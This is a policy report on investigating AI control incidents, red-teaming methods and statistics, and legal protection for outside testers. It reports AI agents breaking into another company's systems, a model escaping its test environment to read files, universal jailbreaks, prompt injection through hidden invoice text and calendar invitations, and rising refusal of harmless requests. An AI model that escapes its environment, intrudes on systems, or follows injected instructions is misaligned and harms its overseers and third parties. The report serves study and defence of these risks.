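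According to Johnson, some critics instead ask why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood, when established cybersecurity firms are available. A security firm would probably be better at tracing a break-in but would not necessarily know how to investigate what led a model to commit one, so this kind of investigation needs both sorts of expertise. A firm that the developer pays also has a reason to soften its findings.

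The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but it doesn't show that OpenAI acted responsibly, because the investigators were not allowed to examine that question. Other developers should give investigators the same early access and raw transcripts, but regulators should not accept the restrictions as normal.

### What a transport-style board could do

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a plane crash without an invitation from the airline. It chooses its own questions, and it can enter the crash site, examine the wreckage, inspect the company's records and subpoena evidence and witnesses. It depends on airlines and manufacturers for technical knowledge, so it lets them take part in investigations, but it keeps their lawyers out and writes the conclusions itself.

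The board determines the probable cause of an accident without deciding who is legally liable, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies some reason to be candid, though victims can still sue using other evidence. The board cannot order anyone to follow its safety recommendations, so its influence depends largely on publishing them and on regulators acting on them.

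Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a similar body for AI, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson reports that it would have five members, with no more than three from the same party. The president would appoint them to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The staff would include engineers and digital forensics experts. The board could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses, but it would not assign legal fault. In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a separate cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

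Markey's board would review attacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so its case would qualify only if the board counted the company as critical infrastructure. The board could do so, because the federal government already lists information technology as a critical sector. The Australian portal would be harder to include. A simpler rule would cover any serious control incident at an American developer, whoever the victim was.

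Subpoenas would not be enough to find out why a model misbehaved. METR has listed the access a root-cause investigation needs, and The Decoder summarized the list in July, before the inquiry was complete. The Hugging Face investigators got less than half of that access.

| Access METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
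| Read complete transcripts or use the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retrain a model without some of its data, to see what caused the behavior | Not part of the inquiry |

The last item is called an ablation test, and METR considers it useful for especially thorough investigations. If a model stops cheating after developers remove a certain kind of training task, that task was probably part of the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts.

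A board would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. According to Johnson, researchers at the frontier companies say there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes in the summer of 2026. A hundred inquiries like the one at OpenAI would cost $40 million in computing alone, at $400,000 each. The board could investigate a few of the worst incidents and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show whether companies were describing their ordinary incidents accurately.

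Aviation investigators also benefit from the rule that airliners must carry flight recorders. The transcripts from OpenAI showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits of the inquiry, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. A law could require developers to record the time of every action by an agent under test, and to store the records where no agent can access them.

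The model itself needs similar treatment. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but this kept the investigators from testing most of what they suspected about it. OpenAI still has copies in restricted storage. Developers could be required to keep such a copy after any serious incident and let investigators run it on an isolated computer, much as an airline has to leave the wreckage for the board to examine.

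## How a red-team exercise is designed, run and reported

Red teams look for weaknesses in an AI system before it does damage, in a setting where a failure hurts nobody. The organizers of an exercise decide which attacker the testers will imitate, who the testers are, how much of the system they can see, how long they have and what counts as a success. Exercises that differ on any of these points can produce very different numbers for the same model. After the exercise, the developer repairs the weaknesses, has testers attack the system again, and reports the results.

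### Choosing an attacker to imitate

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they know and which parts of the system they can reach. For the invoice agent, the attacker might be a supplier who can write anything on an invoice but cannot talk to the agent, or a dishonest clerk who gives the agent instructions every day.

The choice of where to place attacks can matter more than the choice of model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants in a public competition against AI agents succeeded with 27.1% of the attacks they placed in material the agent had to read, but only 5.7% of those they typed to the agent directly. A team that tested only the chat window would have missed the more successful type of attack.

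In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition with an unusually exact threat model. The attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page, could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final answer.

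Real attackers usually know less than this, which makes the test harsher than real life. But they can keep trying over a long exchange, while the competition allowed the agent only one turn. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

### Testers, access and time

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises, mostly by AI companies. The testers were handpicked experts, crowds or other language models. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Testers short of time targeted whatever was easy to break, so harder risks could remain untested.

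Skilled testers can find serious flaws even when time is short. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different forbidden requests. It drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch. Finding it took about six hours, according to Digital Today.

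Most testers have the same access as a customer, sending inputs and reading outputs. Some experts get a version without safeguards, and others get partial information about the safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told outside firms which stage of its defenses had blocked each attempt (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Testers who know which stage blocked them can concentrate on it, so their failure to get through is more reassuring than an ordinary user's.

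Payment rules also affect what testers find. A prize for the most successful attacks encourages testers to reuse one that works. The 2025 competition also paid for speed and for being the first to break a model, which gave testers a reason to look for new attacks.

### What counts as a success

A red-team exercise needs a more specific criterion for success than "the agent misbehaved." In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack passed if it scored above 7 on each criterion. The organizers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the number of successful attacks.

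Small grading errors become serious when software makes hundreds of thousands of attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of 300,000 failed attempts as successes, it produces 300 false successes, which could easily outnumber the real ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used five AI judges to recheck every apparent success and required at least four to agree. This removes many false alarms, though it may also discard real successes that two judges failed to recognize. In the 2025 competition, participants could appeal an automated decision to human experts from the British and American government institutes.

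The denominator of an attack success rate needs as much care as the numerator. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But participants could try an attack privately and ask for a judgment only when it looked promising. They asked for 67,634 judgments, and the success rate per judgment was 12.8%. The 2025 competition's percentages are based on user sessions, so they aren't directly comparable with either figure.

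Some jailbreaks that get past the safeguards are also of little use to an attacker, because they may leave the model confused. OpenAI therefore checked whether a jailbreak got the model to do more of what its policies forbid, and then whether the model could still do the task.

### Public competitions since 2023

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described it for the White House as the first public event of its kind. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which is less than two and a half minutes each.

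| | DEF CON, 2023 | Agent competition, March–April 2025 | Hidden-instruction competition, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Time | 50 minutes each | About a month | Three weeks |
| Targets | Models from eight developers | 22 models acting as agents, 44 scenarios | 13 models acting as agents, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | Over 165,000 messages | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
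| Prizes | A graphics card for winners | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The DEF CON participant and message counts come from the organizers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a game in which contestants tried to get past the models' guardrails, looking for problems with accuracy, privacy and harm to society. CyberScoop concluded that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and showed how hard it would be to build a red-teaming industry.

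A follow-up DEF CON event soon made the format more demanding by counting a finding only if the model's published documentation had not already covered the flaw, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Other organizers looked for a wider range of testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers a NIST pilot in the fall of 2024 that any US resident could join, and a Singaporean exercise on cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

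Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, ran both agent competitions. UK AISI and leading developers sponsored them. In the first, participants broke every model, with over 62,000 successful attacks. Gray Swan and UK AISI then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attempts, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios.

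Participants in the second competition also broke every model, but their success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool. The developer mattered more, which suggests that training for robustness works to some extent. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among the targets, helped write the paper. The organizers limited the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from participants.

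Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a series, with five rounds between January and August 2026. By November, the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had described a three-week bug bounty on the software that companies use to run agents for real customers.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers attack the invoice agent 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the testers can say only that the true success rate is no higher than about 1% per attempt. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

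If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). So a red team can fail 300 times against an agent that an attacker making as many attempts would almost certainly compromise. To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Smaller tests provide much weaker evidence. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists published success rates from 13% to 98% for attacks on agents that operate a computer. When the researchers tried hand-written versions of several well-known attacks on newer models, none of 40 attempts worked. That is encouraging, but 0 out of 40 is consistent with a true success rate of about 7%. The original attackers had also adapted their attacks to their targets, whereas the hand-written versions were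 fixed templates.

The arithmetic doesn't hold when the red team adapts earlier attempts, because the results are then not independent. If its 300 attempts were 30 small variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations of an idea all succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made ten attempts. Ten failures are consistent with as many as 26% of such ideas working. Readers can't see this in a report that gives only the number of attempts.

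An attacker also learns from successful attempts and can repeat them. For example, two agents might each pay 1% of forged invoices. The first has a 1% chance of paying any forgery, while the second always pays one rare kind and refuses all others. They look the same in a random test, but a thief who discovers which kind the second agent pays can send only that kind, and the agent will pay every one.

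Dziemian and colleagues found weaknesses of the second kind. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate over the whole competition, but this does not show that any one attacker's attempts were independent, because the total combines hundreds of people with different skills.

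An average can also hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attacks, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. A business whose work resembled one of those 13 would care much more about the result for that scenario than about the average.

Developers increasingly report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once over several attempts. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 rounds, OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate internal test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts to plant hidden instructions. At that rate, an attacker making 300 independent attempts would still have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

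### People and software

Software is far better than human testers at covering a long list of requests. The Italian researchers tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A person spending ten minutes on each request would need about 1,300 hours, or 33 working weeks, to go through the list once for one model. Software can also repeat the same attacks on every new version, so testers can see whether an earlier fix still works.

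People are better placed to notice kinds of failure that nobody listed in advance, and competitions are a cheap way to recruit them. Prizes came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the 2025 agent competition and $4.60 in the next one. The full cost is considerably higher, because these figures leave out the organizers' staff, the cost of running the models and the unpaid time of everyone who didn't win.

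Automated testing can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated work on Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia GPU. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the compute used by the attacking models.

In the Astra tests, OpenAI's internal searches, which relied heavily on automation, found new jailbreaks, while four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The difference may be due more to access than to automation. The internal testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow, and the outside firms also used software alongside people.

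Automation could spare people some unpleasant work. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups spent 45 minutes trying to get harmful answers from a model. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated effort highest of the six categories and also reported frustration. One asked to stop ten minutes early. The study is too small to show lasting harm, but professional testers may do this work for months. Anthropic requires the platforms that supply its crowd workers to follow its wellness standards. People will still have to read some of the worst material to check the AI judges.

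### Repairing and attacking again

A developer that blocks only the exact attack it received has learned very little, as the invoice firm found when its filter stopped hidden text but not a calendar invitation. OpenAI retested Astra by repeating known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations on them, and searching for new methods. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place and was still testing them when it published the results.

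A model may learn to resist only the attacker it was trained against. To check for this, OpenAI had an attacker that it had not used in training write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the tested model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A retest should also include legitimate requests, because a model can block every forged invoice by rejecting all invoices. SecureBio, an outside tester of biological safeguards, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. That trade-off may be acceptable for biology, but a developer that published only the first result would hide the increase in wrongly refused requests.

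Testing can also continue after release. UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as ongoing work that isn't tied to one launch. This reduces the pressure of a release date, and testers who know the system don't have to start again each time.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone.

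| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | In-house teams and software; four private red-team firms; specialists such as SecureBio and Gray Swan | Mostly in-house; some outside evaluators |
| Access for outsiders | The four firms saw which stage of the safeguards blocked them | Versions with safety training, without it, or both |
| Effort | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated testing | For the earlier Fable 5, over 1,000 hours of outside bug bounty |
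| Failures found | New jailbreaks in internal searches; none that met the criteria from the four firms | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1; one outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 escape its test environment to read files |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's June launch statement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. It measures hours of testing, while OpenAI's figure measures hours of computing, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

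The findings are just as hard to compare. OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that met its criteria for coverage and capability, whereas Anthropic's summary concerns jailbreaks of "critical severity". Either company's statement could be true even if it had found many lesser weaknesses. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* made a similar complaint about the two companies' 2025 cards, which measured resistance to attack in different ways.

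Fable 5 shows why the definition matters. Anthropic said that neither outside red teams nor more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had found a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak that led the government to restrict the model came within days of its release. Anthropic considered that jailbreak narrow, so its earlier statement may well have been correct, but a reader who took "no universal jailbreaks" to mean "no jailbreaks" would have been misled.

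Gray Swan's benchmark is the best basis for comparison because both companies used it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on that test. For a fair comparison, the companies would also have to allow the same number of attempts and use the same safeguards.

### What counts as normal practice

Formal standards are still less strict than the best exercises. NIST's voluntary generative AI profile recommends red teaming but sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts. The standards body ISO has been working on a specification for red-teaming AI systems. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark is narrower but easier to repeat.

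Feffer and colleagues quote the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledging a "lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". They also read the comments NIST received on the subject and found that even companies with red-teaming experience wanted more concrete guidance.

The practices described in the two September cards are closer to a norm than any standard is. Both companies tested before release, used outside testers, gave at least some of them more access than customers get, and reported results on an outside benchmark. A smaller developer could do none of this and still accurately say it had red-teamed its model.

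### The "security theater" critique

Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so they do not claim that it is useless.

They object that the term covers practices with too little in common. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition doesn't specify who does the testing, how long it lasts, which flaws matter or what happens next. Among 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such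 as leaks of private data. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of what went wrong, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

Practice has improved on several of these points. The agent competitions specified the attacker, the goal and the judge, and they focused largely on harms that few people would defend, such as stolen data and unauthorized payments. Their organizers also published enough detail for outsiders to criticize the results.

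Feffer and colleagues proposed that every report should at least cover the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. OpenAI's Astra card does fairly well by this standard. It covers many other tests and explains how OpenAI judged a jailbreak, but OpenAI describes its figure for computing used as partial. The card reports mitigations for the new jailbreaks but not whether they worked. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account would help attackers, but OpenAI could publish each attack's success rate before and after the fix without describing how the attack works.

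The complaint about incompatible practices is still valid. Published success rates range from 13% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from differences in models, attacks and grading, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a headline number alone.

It is harder to judge whether red teaming changes decisions. The finding that none of six exercises stopped a release is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies mostly publish results for models they have released. If a red team had persuaded a company to abandon a model, the company probably wouldn't have published a system card. The same bias affects the 2026 cards. But Feffer and colleagues also point out that an internal team has reasons not to recommend stopping a release, while an outside team usually has no power to stop one, and both problems remain. The most drastic response to a jailbreak in 2026 was the government's suspension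 of Fable 5, which was already on sale.

Developers could answer this part of the criticism by announcing, before testing starts, which result would delay the release. For the invoice agent, the firm might promise not to sell a new version if testers get it to pay a new recipient without approval more than once in 3,000 attempts. Outsiders could then see whether the exercise could affect the release decision, and the firm would have to explain why if it released the agent after a worse result.

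## Legal protection for outside testers and disclosure of flaws

Many people who find flaws in AI systems were not invited to look for them. A graduate student might test the invoice agent as an ordinary customer, without a signed agreement or a contact at the firm. These testers can look for problems that invited red teams missed, and the firm can't choose them for being friendly. But the firm can close their accounts or sue them.

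### What an uninvited tester risks

Outside testers have to get around a model's safeguards to test them, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) documents such terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others. Under these terms, developers can take legal action or close an account without explanation or appeal.

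"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One of the paper's authors, the artist Reid Southen, had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

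This evidence comes from researchers who went ahead with such work, so it can't show how many others gave up. It does suggest that fear may lead some of those who went ahead to study milder attacks instead of the most dangerous ones, or to share their findings only with close contacts. Meta's Llama models were popular with testers partly because anyone could download and test them without risking the loss of an account.

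The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking law, adds to testers' risk because it lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. How the act applies to attacks on AI models is complicated, but Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI had already accused *The New York Times* of hacking over the newspaper's research for its lawsuit against the company.

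In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act, as CyberScoop recounts. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only research into security flaws. Tricking the agent into paying a forged invoice probably counts as finding a security flaw. But the policy may not protect a student who shows that the agent delays payments to suppliers with foreign names, even though that finding is just as important.

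### The 2024 copyright ruling

Copyright law creates another obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, such as studies of biased or sexually explicit output.

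HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) supported the exemption request and pointed to the many signatures on a letter about the lack of legal protection. The signatures show that the worry was widespread, but not how many studies it had stopped. Opponents called the exemption too broad and premature, and said its supporters had not explained which technical measures they needed to get around. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, sided with the researchers, although it thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of what they wanted to do.

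The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201 (Federal Register, 2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgment on the research itself (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Librarian agreed that the subject deserved attention from Congress and regulators.

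The Copyright Office was right that a copyright exemption would not make a company reopen a researcher's account. But a company that reads Section 1201 more broadly than the office does could still sue testers, who would have no exemption to cite.

The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new requests into ten classes and accepts comments until March 22, 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, which it will examine more closely, so security researchers will probably keep their exemption.

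### Two promises from the developer

Longpre and colleagues want developers to protect testers voluntarily through a pair of safe harbors.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue or threaten to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It treats the testing as authorized under anti-hacking law, makes no claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the test. If somebody else sues the tester, the developer states that the research was done in good faith.

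The technical safe harbor covers access, because that promise would not keep the student's account open. Under it, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith testers, offers a transparent appeal when it restricts an account, and reinstates researchers it has wrongly suspended. The developer also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt the company.

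In return, testers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt a service, destroy data or deliberately look at other people's information. If a flaw exposes such information, they must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. Testers are also still subject to criminal law, which a company can't waive. In some places, generating certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose.

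The value of these promises depends heavily on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either could have withdrawn its protection after an embarrassing finding. Longpre and colleagues reject this and propose that testers should have to be able to justify their conduct in court against the published rules. To protect access to accounts, they suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that independent reviewers hear appeals after a suspension. They acknowledge that advance approval would achieve little if a developer accepted only a few friendly partners.

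### Would criminals hide behind a safe harbor?

Protection under the legal safe harbor depends on what testers did, so the objection that a thief could claim to be a researcher is weak. Someone who used a forged invoice to take $40,000 would have broken both the rules and the law. Terms of service also do little to deter people already planning a crime, so the threat of a lawsuit mostly discourages testers who would have reported what they found.

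The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because a developer has to decide about an account before it knows what the user intends. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts in a month and 20 belong to researchers. If it reopened every account whose owner claimed to be doing research, the other 980 owners would soon learn to make the same claim. The developer could avoid this by suspending accounts first and reviewing the suspensions quickly, and researchers whose work can't be interrupted could get approval beforehand.

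Some tests are dangerous even when the tester means well. Instructions for a biological weapon could do as much harm if they leaked from a university as if a criminal had requested them. Developers could reasonably require advance approval for such tests and leave most other testing open to anyone who follows the rules.

### Which companies have adopted such terms

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and on its disclosure page it asks for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". That wording would clearly cover the forged invoice, but it covers the delayed payments less clearly. IBM (2025) likewise defines good-faith research in its safe harbor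 policy as work on security flaws.

The closest thing to a common standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January by HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. The terms cover tests of how an AI system behaves, including attempts to bypass its safeguards, while ordinary security testing comes under a separate HackerOne safe harbor. A company can't decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

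HackerOne aligned these terms with several earlier proposals. One, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a 2024 policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. Another, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, is a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws.

Adopting the AI terms is optional, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programs. The January announcement named Anthropic as a customer but named no company that had adopted the AI terms. Testers therefore have to check each company's program page, where HackerOne displays a badge for each safe harbor.

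Testers should still read the terms of a program that has the badge, because adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which systems the program covers. A company could display the badge while its program covered only its website. The protection also applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. Since the invoice agent runs on a rented model, the student might need promises from both the firm and the model's developer. The commitments HackerOne announced do not mention reinstating suspended accounts, so they are closer to the legal safe harbor than to the technical one.

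### Following one flaw report

Suppose the student finds that the invoice agent follows instructions hidden in calendar invitations. The student's report should give the date, the agent's version and settings, the exact invitation, and what the agent did. It should also include how often the attack worked, in this case 7 of 20 attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

The firm then triages the report by checking it and deciding how urgent it is. Most software bugs recur under the same conditions, so an engineer might try the invitation three times, see nothing wrong and close the case. If the attack works 35% of the time, all three attempts would fail 27% of the time (0.65³). The engineer would need seven attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. If it worked only 5% of the time, the engineer would need 59.

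Next, someone has to work out who else is affected. The fault could be in the firm's filter, the rented model or both, and other models may share it. In the hidden-instruction competition of late 2025, for example, one participant's nearly identical attacks worked on nine models. Software vulnerability records usually list specific products and versions, so if a record named only the invoice agent, a bank that had built a different agent on the same model would not learn from it that its own agent might be affected.

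Telling everyone at once increases the risk of a leak. If 45 organizations receive the details and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one will is about 36%. A coordinator could reduce this risk by telling the model developers first, since repairing one model might protect many of its customers. The flaw database proposed in the House could give NIST part of the coordinator's role.

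The usual 90 days of confidentiality give companies time to repair flaws. With ordinary software, an engineer can often correct the faulty code and show that the attack no longer works, but the agent's makers might only reduce the attack's success rate from 35% to 2%. At 2%, a thief who sent 100 invitations would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. A flaw record should therefore give the measured rate before and after the repair instead of marking the flaw "fixed". The firm should also retest after each model update, because the flaw could return.

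When the 90 days end, some developers may still be working on a fix. Publishing the invitation would endanger their customers, but waiting for the slowest company would let it keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The student could publish the type of flaw and the success rates on schedule and withhold the invitation's text. The bank would then have enough information to start testing its own agent.

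### What each route rewards

How the student reports the flaw also affects which findings reach the public.

| Route | What it rewards | What it may suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Flaws the company has asked for and can reproduce | Harms outside the program; early publication |
| Invited program | Thorough testing with extra access | Work by people without connections; criticism that could cost the next invitation |
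| Open disclosure | Findings that other developers and the public can use | Findings that could bring a ban or lawsuit |

In early 2024, the safe harbors in companies' bounty programs mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Bounties have since expanded to jailbreaks, as in Anthropic's testing of Fable 5. But a bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks would give testers little reason to report a narrow one, even though a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow led the government to restrict Fable 5.

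Invited testers often get better access, but the company chooses them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. Open disclosure lets anyone contribute and makes a flaw harder to hide, but attackers can read the results too. A bounty works best alongside an open route with a publication deadline, so that a company that pays for a report can't keep it secret permanently.

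### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and staff messages about advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Washington Post*.

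Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral gained limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems, as *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports. These systems held some business contact details and basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or model weights.

Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty program. It says it followed best practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum, and that the results should be a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organizations. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed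 its outside software better.

Anthropic replies that Cathedral broke some of the program's rules, did not accurately disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated the implications for national security. The company says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours may cover only the successful part of the work.

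Stamos's opinion supports the view that the finding is important, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. A tester can find a real flaw by going too far, or exaggerate the results of legitimate research. Cathedral sells security tools, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising, while Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look small.

An AI research safe harbor would probably not have resolved the dispute. The agents were Cathedral's tools, and they targeted business software that other companies also used. Anthropic could promise not to sue over access to its own data, but it could not promise that the software's supplier wouldn't sue.

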